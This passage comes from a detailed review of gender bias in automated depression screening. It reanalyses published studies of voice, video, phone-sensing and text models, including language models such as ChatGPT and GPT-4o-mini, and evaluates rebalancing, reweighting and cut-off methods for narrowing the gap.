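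In the final test, on 671 calls, the model's estimates were off by an average of 3.95 points for women and 4.29 for men. Agreement with the true scores, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for the 462 women and 0.54 for the 207 men. This is fairly good evidence that the model is about equally precise for both. But the average error doesn't distinguish estimates that are too high from those that are too low. If the model scored every man two points too low and every woman two points too high, the average errors would be equal, but depressed men would miss the cut-off more often than depressed women.

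The paper reports a sensitivity and specificity of 72% for both men and women. It gives the same figures for every age group and every level of social disadvantage, including a group of only 51 people. These are probably the overall results repeated in each column, and so do not show that sensitivity is equal for men and women.

In 42 calls, the model's estimate differed from the questionnaire result by at least two severity categories. Therapists who listened to these calls without seeing either score agreed with the model twice as often as with the questionnaire. A voice model may therefore catch some people who play down their symptoms on a form, but Karlin and colleagues do not say how many of them were men.

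### Clearance and sale

In late October 2026, none of these tools had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI and had said that none was for mental health. But Moen points out that the FDA's list includes six aids for diagnosing autism.

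Kintsugi had tried to get FDA clearance. According to FDA slides, a new diagnostic device for mental health may need to go through the De Novo pathway, which is for types of device with no approved predecessor. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a presentation on the FDA's website, Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, lists four preparatory meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025. The company began a study of 1,000 people in March 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*. The study was to compare the tool with clinicians' diagnostic interviews instead of the PHQ-9. DecenTrialz, a trial directory, lists subgroup analyses among the planned results.

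According to Chang's slides, 35% of people would get an indeterminate result. She argued that this was still a huge improvement, since fewer than 4% of primary care visits in the United States include any screening. But such a large group matters for an audit by gender. A tool could look equally sensitive for men and women simply because it gave indeterminate results for more of the men who were hard to classify.

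Kintsugi shut down in early 2026. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reports in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that the company had spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed its De Novo request. Chang announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company would release its core work to the public.

The released model is a successor to the one in the published study. In *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz describe training and testing it on recordings from about 35,000 people. They warn that it may have demographic biases and give no separate accuracy figures for men and women. They have released the model's scores with questionnaire totals and demographic data so that users can choose their own cut-offs. Outside researchers could use these files to check whether men still score lower than women with the same PHQ-9 total.

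Voice tools are on the market despite lacking clearance. In June 2026, Canary Speech (2026) announced that its voice analysis software was available through Zoom's app marketplace for use in telehealth visits.

### Faces in two kinds of conversation

There is much less evidence on video. *Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026) compared an older, classical method of detecting depression from the face with a newer, deep-learning one. The classical method calculated statistics on facial action units and on face and head movements, then passed them to a simple classifier. The deep-learning method used features that a neural network had learned from nine million face images.

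They tried both in two settings. In one, 148 mothers spent about 15 minutes trying to resolve a disagreement with their adolescent child. In the other, clinicians interviewed 50 patients, 18 men and 32 women, up to four times during treatment for depression. These patients counted as depressed if a clinician rated them at least 15 on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of severity. All of them had been depressed at the start, so the task was to tell whether they still were, not to find unrecognised cases.

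Neither method was accurate. In the patient interviews, the classical method averaged 63% across depressed and non-depressed sessions and the deep method 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The sex comparison used the equalised odds ratio. To calculate it, one divides the lower sensitivity by the higher, does the same for the false positive rates, and takes the smaller result, so that 1 means equal treatment:

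| Method | Equalised odds ratio, men and women |
|---|---|
| Deep | 0.741 |
| Classical, action units only | 0.979 |
| Classical, face and head movement only | 0.796 |
| Classical, both | 0.802 |

Bilalpur and colleagues conclude that the classical method was significantly fairer in this setting. (The paper's closing section mistakenly attributes this result to the mother-child recordings, which included no men.) The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. If depression was equally common in the men's and women's sessions, about 19 men's sessions and 35 women's sessions were free of it. A model with an underlying false positive rate of 40% for both sexes would then typically show a gap of about 11 percentage points by chance, and a ratio of about 0.76. The real uncertainty is even larger because the same people were interviewed repeatedly. The ratios also don't show whether the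 deep method missed more men or more women.

When the researchers trained a model on one set of recordings and tested it on the other, average accuracy fell to between 45% and 54%, about what guessing would achieve. The settings differed in almost everything, including the task, the camera angle and the definition of depression, so the drop can't be attributed to gender. Still, it means that a fairness result from clinical interviews is weak evidence of how the same system would treat men and women in another kind of conversation.

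### Phones and daily routines

A phone can record where its owner goes, when the screen is on, and how often they call or write to others. Someone who becomes depressed may stay at home more, sleep at odd hours and contact fewer friends. In an exploratory study, *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022) examined gender bias in software that uses such data.

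Work and caring for others can produce the same patterns in phone data as depression. A phone in use at 3 a.m. could belong to someone with insomnia, a nurse on a night shift or the parent of a newborn. Someone who spends the day within 200 metres of home could be withdrawing from other people or looking after a toddler.

An invented example shows how this can create a gender gap when depression affects everyone in the same way. Suppose depression adds two hours a day at home, and the software flags anyone who averages more than 16 hours. Hours at home follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two hours in each group:

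| | Average hours at home if healthy | Average if depressed | Healthy people flagged | Depressed people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who work outside the home | 13 | 15 | 7% | 31% |
| People who care for someone at home | 17 | 19 | 69% | 93% |

If 20% of men and 40% of women are carers, the software detects 43% of depressed men and 56% of depressed women. It also wrongly flags 19% of healthy men and 32% of healthy women. Separate cut-offs for men and women would narrow these gaps but not remove their cause. The software would still mistake a healthy father at home with his children for a depressed one and miss depression in a mother with an office job.

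Comparing people with their own earlier weeks works better than comparing them with other people, because it removes stable differences in routine. It fails when someone's routine changes. The birth of a child, redundancy or a parent's illness can keep someone at home, and can also set off a depression. Software that uses movement data would need to ask users about such events, or at least ask when their movement changes suddenly.

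### Remote interviews

Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, recorded interviews with 73 people over Zoom. They trained separate classifiers on facial expressions, voice, language and heart rate, then combined the classifiers. Software can estimate heart rate from slight changes in the colour of the face. Clinicians supplied the main label, which covered any mental health condition in the past 12 months, so this is only partly a test of depression detection. By that label, 51 of the 73 people had a condition.

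Across all the classifiers, F1 scores were higher for men than for women, with a reported p-value below 0.001. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because the researchers split the same 73 people into training and test groups 100 times, and the significance test seems to have treated the repeats as independent. Only 22 participants were healthy, so a few unusual women could account for the difference. F1 also does not show whether the classifiers missed depression in more women or raised more false alarms about them.

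No type of input was consistently the fairest across gender, race, age and education. Setting a separate cut-off for each group brought the error rates closer together but lowered F1 by 0.06 on average. Jiang and colleagues left the two nonbinary participants out of the gender analysis because there were too few to assess.

### Which way the errors run

The tests differ in whom they recorded and in what they can show about missed cases:

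| Test | Who was recorded | Label | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, voice | DAIC-WOZ benchmark | PHQ-8 | More men missed, but only seven depressed people of each gender |
| Mazur and colleagues, voice | Volunteers from social media | PHQ-9 | More men missed; more healthy women flagged |
| Norbury and colleagues, voice and words | Paid volunteers | Self-report | Equal separation; direction of errors unclear |
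| Karlin and colleagues, voice and words | Health plan members on real calls | PHQ-8 | Similar precision; missed cases unclear |
| Bilalpur and colleagues, video | Patients in treatment | Clinician's rating | Too few men to tell |
| Jiang and colleagues, mixed | Volunteers interviewed remotely | Clinician's diagnosis | Lower F1 for women; missed cases unclear |

The evidence that voice systems miss more depressed men comes mainly from the Kintsugi study, which is large enough to be convincing about that tool. There is no comparable evidence here that any system misses more depressed women. The closest comes from the remote interviews and the Chinese voice recordings, on which Cameron and colleagues' models gave women fewer positive results, but neither has separate sensitivity figures for men and women.

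The two tests that used recordings from actual care, the insurance calls and the treatment interviews, do not give usable sensitivities either. A health service that wanted to buy a voice or video tool today would have to measure the tool's sensitivity in its own male and female patients, preferably against clinical interviews.

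## Tests of text classifiers and language models

Some of the voice systems also analyse the words people use. Researchers can collect much larger samples of text than of recordings, because people post millions of messages online. Text also leaves out the sound of a person's voice, the most obvious clue to their gender, although men and women may still choose different words.

### How men and women write about distress

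Park, Yaden and colleagues (2016), in *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, analysed 10 million Facebook messages from more than 52,000 users. Most language differed little by gender. Women wrote more about friends, family and social life, while men swore more, expressed more anger and wrote more about objects. These were ordinary users, so the study can't show whether depression changes men's and women's writing differently.

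*Displayed Depression Symptoms on Facebook at Two Time Points* looked at depression directly and found no gender difference in how often people displayed symptoms or which symptoms they displayed. The researchers suggest that men may feel freer to disclose symptoms online, but also that the study's coding may have missed some of the men's disclosures.

Even if men and women disclose equally, a classifier can make more mistakes with one group. According to *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more than others do, and women use these words more than men. A classifier that counted only these words would tend to flag more healthy women than healthy men. A classifier can also use gender itself as a sign of depression, as it can with the DAIC-WOZ voices. In *Multimodal mental health analysis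 in social media*, 1,464 Twitter users stated their gender, and female users were strongly overrepresented in the depressed group.

### Posts that the authors labelled themselves

Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, analysed 1,711,514 posts from TalkLife, a social media platform where people write about their feelings and tag each post with a mood. The posts each had one of 16 mood tags and came from 146,883 users who gave their gender as male or female. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, with two competing hypotheses: classifiers might do worse on women's posts, because training data often contains fewer women, or on men's, because men tend to express their feelings less clearly.

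The plan covered nine classifiers. Three count words from emotion dictionaries, and six are neural networks. Smirnov and colleagues reduced every output to positive, negative or neutral and measured two kinds of error:

- **Valence error:** the classifier gets the direction wrong, for example by calling a sad post positive.
- **Salience error:** the classifier misses the emotion and calls the post neutral.

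Valence error leaves out posts labelled neutral, and salience error leaves out posts labelled positive. If a classifier labels 60 of 100 sad posts negative, 10 positive and 30 neutral, its valence error is 10/(10 + 60), or 14%, its salience error is 30/(30 + 60), or 33%, and its total error is 40%.

Valence error was significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment (nine classifiers, each tested on positive and negative posts), 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and broader emotion, and 115 of 144 combinations of classifier and mood tag. No error rate was significantly higher for women. Smirnov and colleagues also tested nine language models outside the registered plan, and these made more errors of both kinds on men's posts.

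These results don't independently confirm each other, because every classifier used the same posts and the average user wrote about 12 of them. But with so many users, the consistent direction of the results is convincing.

To show the size of the gap, Smirnov and colleagues calculated how much more often a classifier detects an emotion in women's posts than in men's:

relative gap = (1 − e) ÷ [1 − (e + Δ)] − 1

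Here e is the total error rate for women and Δ is the extra error for men. The last column below shows what the average gap would mean for a classifier that detects the emotion in 70% of women's posts:

| Mood tag | Average relative gap | Men's posts detected, if 70% of women's are |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 24% | 57% |
| Furious | 17% | 60% |
| Lonely | 16% | 61% |
| Anxious | 12% | 62% |
| Sad | 9% | 64% |
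| Angry | 5% | 66% |
| Annoyed | 4% | 67% |

The gap is largest for excitement, so the problem extends beyond distress. A screening system that counted negative posts would undercount men's, but if it compared negative posts with positive ones, its errors would go in both directions and partly cancel out.

### Why outside labels would hide the gap

Most emotion benchmarks use labels from readers rather than from the person who wrote the text. If readers miss sadness more often in men's writing than in women's, and a classifier learns to do the same, a test against the readers' labels will hide the gap, just as a test against biased questionnaire labels would. Testing against the writers' own labels can reveal it.

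Smirnov and colleagues tested whether human readers are worse at identifying emotions in men's writing than in women's. They used an existing set of 1,001 short descriptions of events that had made the writer feel a particular emotion. Five annotators read each description with the emotion word removed and chose from seven emotions. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. The majority answer was wrong for 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.047).

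Biased training labels could therefore explain part of the classifiers' gap, and better labels would fix that part. But men may also express less of what they feel in the text. Better labels would not fix that, because neither people nor software could infer the feelings they left out from the words alone.

The study is about emotion, and a sad post is not by itself a sign of depression. It covers only English text and two genders. To protect users' privacy, the researchers ran all the language models on their own computers, which excluded the largest commercial models. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They gave every model the same simple prompt.

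### Two different failures

None of the TalkLife classifiers received the author's gender, so they made more errors on men's posts because of something in the writing or the labels. A language model can also fail by giving a different answer when only the stated gender changes.

A screening model can make more errors for one gender, and it can change its answer when only a patient's stated gender changes. Researchers test for the first failure by comparing error rates on real texts by men and women. They test for the second by giving the model two copies of a text that differ only in words such as "man" and "woman". A model that passes the second test could still miss more depressed men if men describe their symptoms less clearly. Equal overall error rates don't rule out the second failure either, because the model could still change its answer for individual patients.

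### ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 and Bard

In late 2023, Spitale, Cheong and Gunes gave transcripts from DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Meta's LLaMA 2 and Google's Bard (*Underneath the Numbers*, 2024). They prompted each model for a depression score from 0 to 24. One version of the prompt did not mention gender, another added a sentence such as "Consider that the participant is a female", and a third put the word "female" or "male" into the description of the scale. The stated gender was always the participant's real one, so the study did not test whether swapping it would change the score.

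ChatGPT was the most accurate of the three. Its published accuracy, precision and F1 scores fit the following counts. The totals exceed the number of people in the test sets, probably because the researchers cut long interviews into passages:

| Data and prompt | Depressed women flagged | Depressed men flagged | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, gender not mentioned | 11 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 47 | 11 of 67 |
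| DAIC-WOZ, gender in a sentence | 10 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 47 | 9 of 67 |
| DAIC-WOZ, gender in the scale | 8 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 47 | 11 of 67 |
| E-DAIC, gender not mentioned | 6 of 20 | 0 of 19 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 74 |
| E-DAIC, gender in a sentence | 3 of 20 | 1 of 19 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 74 |
| E-DAIC, gender in the scale | 1 of 20 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 74 |

When the prompt left out gender, ChatGPT found a similar share of depressed women and men in DAIC-WOZ but missed every depressed man in E-DAIC. The published statistical parity ratio for E-DAIC is 16.28, meaning that ChatGPT flagged women at about 16 times the rate of men, but this is based on only seven flags for women and one for men. The published equal opportunity ratio of 1.27 cannot be the ratio of ChatGPT's sensitivities for women and men, because its sensitivity for men was zero.

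Mentioning gender lowered the share of depressed women flagged in both datasets. In DAIC-WOZ, it also raised the share of depressed men flagged, from five of 10 passages to eight. A model that treated "female" as evidence of depression would have shown the opposite pattern. However, ChatGPT ran at a setting that makes its answers partly random, and 10 passages are far too few for a firm conclusion.

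Spitale and colleagues judged LLaMA 2 the fairest by their numerical criteria, but when the prompt did not mention gender, it was right only 47% of the time on DAIC-WOZ and 51% on E-DAIC. ChatGPT's accuracy on DAIC-WOZ was 79%, no better than if it had flagged nobody as depressed.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 to rate the gender fairness of their own and each other's explanations. Both models' responses recommended avoiding assumptions and using gender-neutral language, but LLaMA 2's responses sometimes contradicted this advice by recommending feminine wording for a woman. The exercise assessed the wording of the explanations and did not change any prediction, so a neutrally worded explanation could still accompany a missed case.

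### Mental-RoBERTa and GPT-4o-mini

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, compared two kinds of model on DAIC-WOZ transcripts. One was Mental-RoBERTa, a fairly small network that had already learned from texts about mental health and that they trained further on the interviews. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which received one, three or five labelled interviews as examples in its prompt. The false alarm rates here follow from the published sensitivity and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

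| Model and method | Depressed women flagged | Depressed men flagged | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa, ordinary training | 53% | 39% | 8% | 5% |
| Mental-RoBERTa, worst-group loss | 82% | 73% | 35% | 32% |
| Mental-RoBERTa, penalty on the gap | 81% | 77% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example, plain prompt | 81% | 74% | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example, list of cues | 85% | 80% | 29% | 40% |
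| GPT-4o-mini, one example, cues and fairness instructions | 81% | 78% | 27% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini, five examples, cues and fairness instructions | 87% | 88% | 49% | 58% |

With ordinary training, Mental-RoBERTa missed more depressed men than depressed women. Junias and colleagues tried two changes to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The worst-group loss counts only the error of whichever group the model currently handles worst. The other method adds a penalty for the largest difference between groups:

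total loss = ordinary loss + λ × largest difference in loss between two groups

A larger λ gives equality more weight. The gap in sensitivity shrank from 14 percentage points to 8 with the worst-group loss and to 4 with the penalty, but false alarms rose sharply. With the penalty, the model flagged nearly two thirds of healthy people. The researchers had also changed the data to include equal numbers of depressed and healthy men and women, so the new losses may not be the only reason sensitivity rose.

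GPT-4o-mini started with a smaller gap in sensitivity, 7 points with the plain prompt. With the fairness instructions to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes, the gap was 3 points. Junias and colleagues describe the differences between men and women under the plain prompt and the list of cues as significant, but the p-values in their table are 0.070 and 0.088. Sensitivity varied by about 10 points across the 20 trials, so the improvement could easily be chance. Adding three examples to the plain prompt reduced the gap to 2 points without any fairness instructions.

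The fairness score in this study is based only on sensitivity, so it leaves out false alarms. With the plain prompt and one example, GPT-4o-mini flagged 36% of healthy men and 23% of healthy women. It also detected a smaller share of depressed men than of depressed women, so it was worse at separating depressed from healthy men. This is a larger problem than low sensitivity alone, because a separate cut-off for men could not bring both kinds of error down to the women's level, whereas one could with Kintsugi's voice tool.

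The labels may also contain an error. Junias and colleagues count 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men, almost exactly the numbers in the training and development portions of DAIC-WOZ. They probably counted the 14 depressed people in the test portion, seven women and seven men, as healthy. Since the mistake would affect as many women as men, it would not explain the extra false alarms for men.

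Evidence from other languages is mixed. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) used transcripts of short spoken answers in English, Spanish and Dutch to classify people's PHQ-8 scores as high or low. They compared seven older models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, on samples balanced by age and gender. The effect of gender varied between models, while age consistently had a larger effect.

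### Fairness instructions and multimodal models

In *FAIR_XAI*, Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested two small models that can process images as well as text, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision. The models received transcripts, written measurements of the voice and face, and the participant's gender, but not the videos themselves.

The researchers then added instructions to the prompt for the model to reason step by step before answering and to follow fairness rules, such as ignoring gender and correcting itself if it detected a demographic assumption. They tested the prompts on the 56 people in the E-DAIC test set.

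The published scores for Phi-3.5-Vision fit one set of counts. The paper does not name the two gender groups in these results, but the smaller one is probably the women, since a much larger share of it is depressed, as Kim and colleagues also found for women in E-DAIC:

| Phi-3.5-Vision | Depressed women flagged | Depressed men flagged | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
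| Original prompt | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 34 |
| With reasoning and fairness rules | 7 of 8 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 5 | 13 of 34 |

With the new prompt, the model identified two more depressed people of each gender and wrongly flagged ten more healthy men. The prompt mainly made the model more likely to flag anyone, and the gender gap in sensitivity barely changed, from 7 to 10 points. Because the prompt combined step-by-step reasoning with fairness rules, the experiment can't show which of them had this effect.

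Qwen2-VL achieved what Chiang and colleagues call "perfect equal opportunity" both before and after the intervention. It flagged 54 of the 56 people with the original prompt and 55 with the new one, including every depressed person of either gender both times. In a separate attempt to train fairness into classifiers built on the two models, the classifiers flagged nobody, so sensitivity was zero for both genders.

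The new prompt widened the gender gap in sensitivity for both models on a second dataset, which had repeated sessions from 11 people and labels based on their reported mood. With Qwen2-VL, the gap rose from 7 to 42 percentage points. The sample is too small for the size of this change to mean much, but the result does not support the idea that fairness instructions reliably help.

Adding another type of input doesn't reliably narrow the gender gap either. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well speech models recognise emotions with and without a transcript. A transcript usually improved accuracy, but it narrowed the gender gap in some models and widened it in others. They also trained a model with a penalty on the largest gender gap within any language. The penalty reduced the average gap from 5.0 to 4.3 percentage points for speech alone but left it almost unchanged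 with a transcript (3.4 and 3.5).

### Changing only the stated gender

The swap experiment closest to depression screening concerns eating disorders. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short case descriptions that varied the patient's gender, ethnicity, age, income, command of English and place of residence. Half described clear anorexia, and the rest were ambiguous, with signs such as weight loss, reduced appetite and social withdrawal that could also suggest depression. Ten language models from five families named the most likely diagnosis.

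The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly all the clear cases, whatever the patient's background. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed major depression in 49.1% of men and 37.4% of women, the reverse of what one would expect if they simply associated depression with women. They also diagnosed anorexia less often in women (17.5%) than in men (29.8%), so they were not just following the higher rate of anorexia among women.

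However, the whole gap in depression diagnoses comes from White women, whom the ten models never diagnosed with depression in 720 answers. Among Black, Latine and Asian patients combined, the published percentages imply a rate of about 50% for women and 49% for men. A rate of exactly zero across ten models is so extreme that other researchers should check whether White women's vignettes had the same clinical text as the other patients' vignettes. If they did, the result shows a strong combined effect of gender and ethnicity, and an average gender effect would be misleading.

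In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026), four models were given 50 vignettes from 44 medical specialties. When a vignette did not mention the patient's sex and the models had to guess it, they labelled the psychiatric patients female every time. Women's higher rate of depression could justify guessing female somewhat more often than male, but not every time. Only a few of the vignettes can have been psychiatric, given the number of specialties. When allowed to decline to answer, the models did so in 58% to 100% of all cases, depending on the model.

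Tsintsiper and colleagues then asked for the five most likely diagnoses for male and female versions of each vignette. At a medium level of randomness, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of cases. Some of that variation would probably appear even if the model received the same version twice, so without that comparison it is unclear how much the patient's sex contributed.

Language models can also affect screening indirectly, by summarising the records a clinician reads. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the gender in records for 617 older people in London and had several models summarise both versions. Summaries from Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences. Those from Google's Gemma emphasised men's physical and mental health more, and more often played down women's needs. A clinician who relied on Gemma's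 summaries might therefore overlook a woman's depression even if the original record described it clearly.

Swapping gender can also reduce bias. *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (Sogancioglu and Kaya, 2022) examined four sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Each set linked depression more closely with one gender, though which gender varied by set. The bias carried over to classifiers that used the embeddings. Adding copies of the training texts with the gender words swapped reduced it significantly. This should help with the words "he" and "she", but it would not make a man's vague description of his mood any clearer.

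A direct test of how a patient's stated gender affects depression screening would use interview transcripts paired with a clinician's diagnosis. Each model would receive three versions of every transcript, with the patient described as a man, as a woman or without a gender. Running each version several times would show how much the answers vary by chance. Comparing the answers with the diagnoses would show whether changing the gender made the model more or less accurate.

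Such a test would need current models. The 2024 depression study used models from 2023, and the GPT-4o-mini version in the 2026 diagnosis study dates from July 2024. The newest model with a dated version in McCalla and colleagues' experiment is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. They left out the GPT-5 family, although it was available when they collected most of their data in October 2025. By December 2026, most of these models were several generations behind those in general use, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a newer model would assess depressed men and women.

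## Ways of reducing the gap and how well they work

Developers can try to close a gender gap by changing the training data, the features, the training procedure, the model's output or the labels. Which of these helps depends on the cause of the gap. If depressed men are labelled as healthy, for example, adding more recordings of men won't help. Better labels won't fix a model that gives all men lower scores than women. Adding fairness instructions to a language model's prompt has not reliably narrowed the gap.

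### Rebalancing the training data

If the women in a training set are more often depressed than the men, a developer can discard recordings until every combination of gender and label is equally common. When Bailey and Plumbley did this, F1 for depressed men rose in nearly all their models. However, this leaves less data for training. Hu and colleagues had 142 people for training, but only 19 were depressed men, so they had to leave out 66 people to get four groups of 19.

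Two other methods keep everyone. Mixup creates artificial participants by blending real ones. The new features are λ × (one person's features) + (1 − λ) × (another's), with λ between 0 and 1, and the new label is the same blend of their labels. Reweighing makes some people count for more during training:

weight = share of everyone with that label ÷ share of the person's own gender with that label

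In the DAIC-WOZ training set, 22% of the men and 39% of the women have a depression label, compared with 29% of all participants. Weighting counts each depressed man as 1.30 people and each depressed woman as 0.75. After weighting, gender alone no longer predicts the label.

Hu and colleagues tried discarding people, and also blending people of the same gender and label, on the two networks that had flagged women about twice as often as men. These counts reproduce their published scores:

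| | Depressed women flagged | Depressed men flagged | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, unchanged | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 17 | 2 of 16 |
| First network, people discarded | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| First network, people blended | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Second network, unchanged | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 17 | 1 of 16 |
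| Second network, people discarded | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| Second network, people blended | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 17 | 2 of 16 |

Discarding people made the flagging rates nearly equal, but each network then found one fewer depressed person overall. With blending, each network found one more, but also raised one more false alarm. Differences of one person are too small to rank the methods.

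In *Towards Gender Fairness for Mental Health Prediction*, Cheong and colleagues compared three remedies on two depression datasets. Depresjon contains 693 days of wristband movement data from 55 people, and D-Vlog contains 961 YouTube video diaries. Men are the smaller group in both. Mixup adds training examples made by blending existing ones. Loss reweighting makes errors on the smaller group count for more during training. Reject-option classification changes the model's output when the model is unsure, classifying members of a chosen group as depressed whenever the predicted probability is between 0.4 and 0.6.

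| Dataset and remedy | Accuracy | Sensitivity ratio, men to women | Flagging ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depresjon, none | 72% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Depresjon, mixup | 77% | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| Depresjon, loss reweighting | 76% | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Depresjon, reject option | 74% | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| D-Vlog, none | 64% | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| D-Vlog, mixup favouring men | 66% | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| D-Vlog, mixup favouring women | 65% | 1.24 | 1.01 |
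| D-Vlog, loss reweighting favouring men | 65% | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| D-Vlog, loss reweighting favouring women | 65% | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| D-Vlog, reject option favouring men | 64% | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| D-Vlog, reject option favouring women | 64% | 1.16 | 0.92 |

On the Depresjon dataset, all three remedies raised accuracy. Mixup and the reject option pushed the ratio of men's to women's flagging rates above the accepted limit of 1.20, but this is not a fault here. Depressed people contributed 52% of the men's days of data and 34% of the women's, so a perfect classifier would have a ratio of 1.51.

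The D-Vlog results surprised the researchers. Men made only a third of the videos, yet the unchanged model found a slightly larger share of depressed men than of depressed women. Adding artificial data for men widened that gap, and adding artificial data for women widened it by almost the same amount. If a shortage of one gender had caused the gap, the two changes should have had opposite effects.

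Cheong and colleagues suspect that the way the videos were prepared contributed to the gap. The software kept only the first 596 seconds of each video, the average length, which cut the end off 41% of women's videos and 30% of men's. They also suggest that depression may be harder to recognise in women. Retraining the model on full-length videos would test the first explanation. The figures are averages of only three training runs, so some of the differences between rows may be due to chance.

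### Corrections in four large datasets

Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, had far more people to work with. Their models predicted depression from health, lifestyle and life history instead of voice or video. Before any correction, the simpler of their two models had these gaps:

| Data | People | Depressed | Women's sensitivity minus men's |
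|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, British adults | 461,033 | 18,112 | 11 points |
| NHANES, US health survey | 36,259 | 3,168 | 17 points |
| FUUS, French students | 4,184 | 528 | Not significant |
| LONGSCAN, US young people at risk of maltreatment | 911 | 363 | 41 points |

The gap was significant in the three datasets where depression was more common among women, but not in the French one, where men and women had similar rates. One would expect this if the models treated being female as evidence of depression. In LONGSCAN, sex was the most important variable.

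Dang and colleagues tried five corrections in 32 combinations of model, dataset and personal characteristic, such as sex, age or income. They scored each correction on accuracy and equal sensitivity, with more weight on accuracy. Their own method, which sets a separate cut-off for each disadvantaged group, came first 18 times, and reweighing came first 12 times. Deleting the characteristic from the data never came first, probably because it can still be inferred from other answers.

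In LONGSCAN, every correction for sex significantly reduced balanced accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, though it is nearly five times the size of DAIC-WOZ's.

### Adjusting features and training separate models

A developer can also remove the ordinary differences between men's and women's voices before training, by measuring each person against others of the same gender:

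normalised value = (person's value − gender's average) ÷ gender's standard deviation

Comparing each person with the average for their gender works well when depression shifts a feature equally in both genders, as in the invented example where it lowered pitch by 8 Hz in both. But these averages include depressed people. At the depression rates in the DAIC-WOZ training set, a depressed woman would be 4.9 Hz below the women's average and a depressed man 6.2 Hz below the men's, so the same illness would look milder in the woman. Using the average of healthy people in each gender avoids this.

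A Korean study shows why developers might want to normalise voice measures by gender. In *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments*, Jeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) recorded 89 older people with mild cognitive impairment reading aloud. Their best model used the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which differ considerably between men and women. Among recordings of people without depression, it wrongly flagged 43 of 112 from women and 5 of 56 from men. The researchers suggest normalising by gender but did not test it. Normalising might not be enough, since women still averaged slightly lower than men on the gender-corrected measure of vowel space in the DAIC interviews.

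Separate models for men and women go further. Stratou and colleagues tested gender-dependent classifiers in 2013. In speech research, Vlasenko, Sagha and colleagues (2017) used vowel features chosen by gender in *Implementing Gender-Dependent Vowel-Level Analysis for Boosting Speech-Based Depression Recognition*, and *Enhancing speech-based depression detection through gender dependent vowel-level formant features* describes separate classifiers as well. *A Novel Decision Tree for Depression Recognition in Speech* (2020) reports 75.8% accuracy for its male model and 68.5% for its female model. Accuracy depends on how many people in each group are depressed, so the difference does not establish that the male model was better at detecting depression.

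Separate models for men and women can learn a sign that appears only in men, but each has less data to learn from. The DAIC-WOZ training set has 31 depressed people, 14 men and 17 women. If depression changes a feature by 0.43 standard deviations, as it did for vowel space, the margin of error on that estimate is about ±0.42 when men and women are analysed together with an adjustment for gender. In separate analyses, it is ±0.59 for men and ±0.61 for women, which is too wide to show reliably that the feature matters for either group.

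Splitting the data gives more accurate estimates on average only if the effect of depression differs between men and women by more than

√(1/14 + 1/49 + 1/17 + 1/27) = 0.43 standard deviations,

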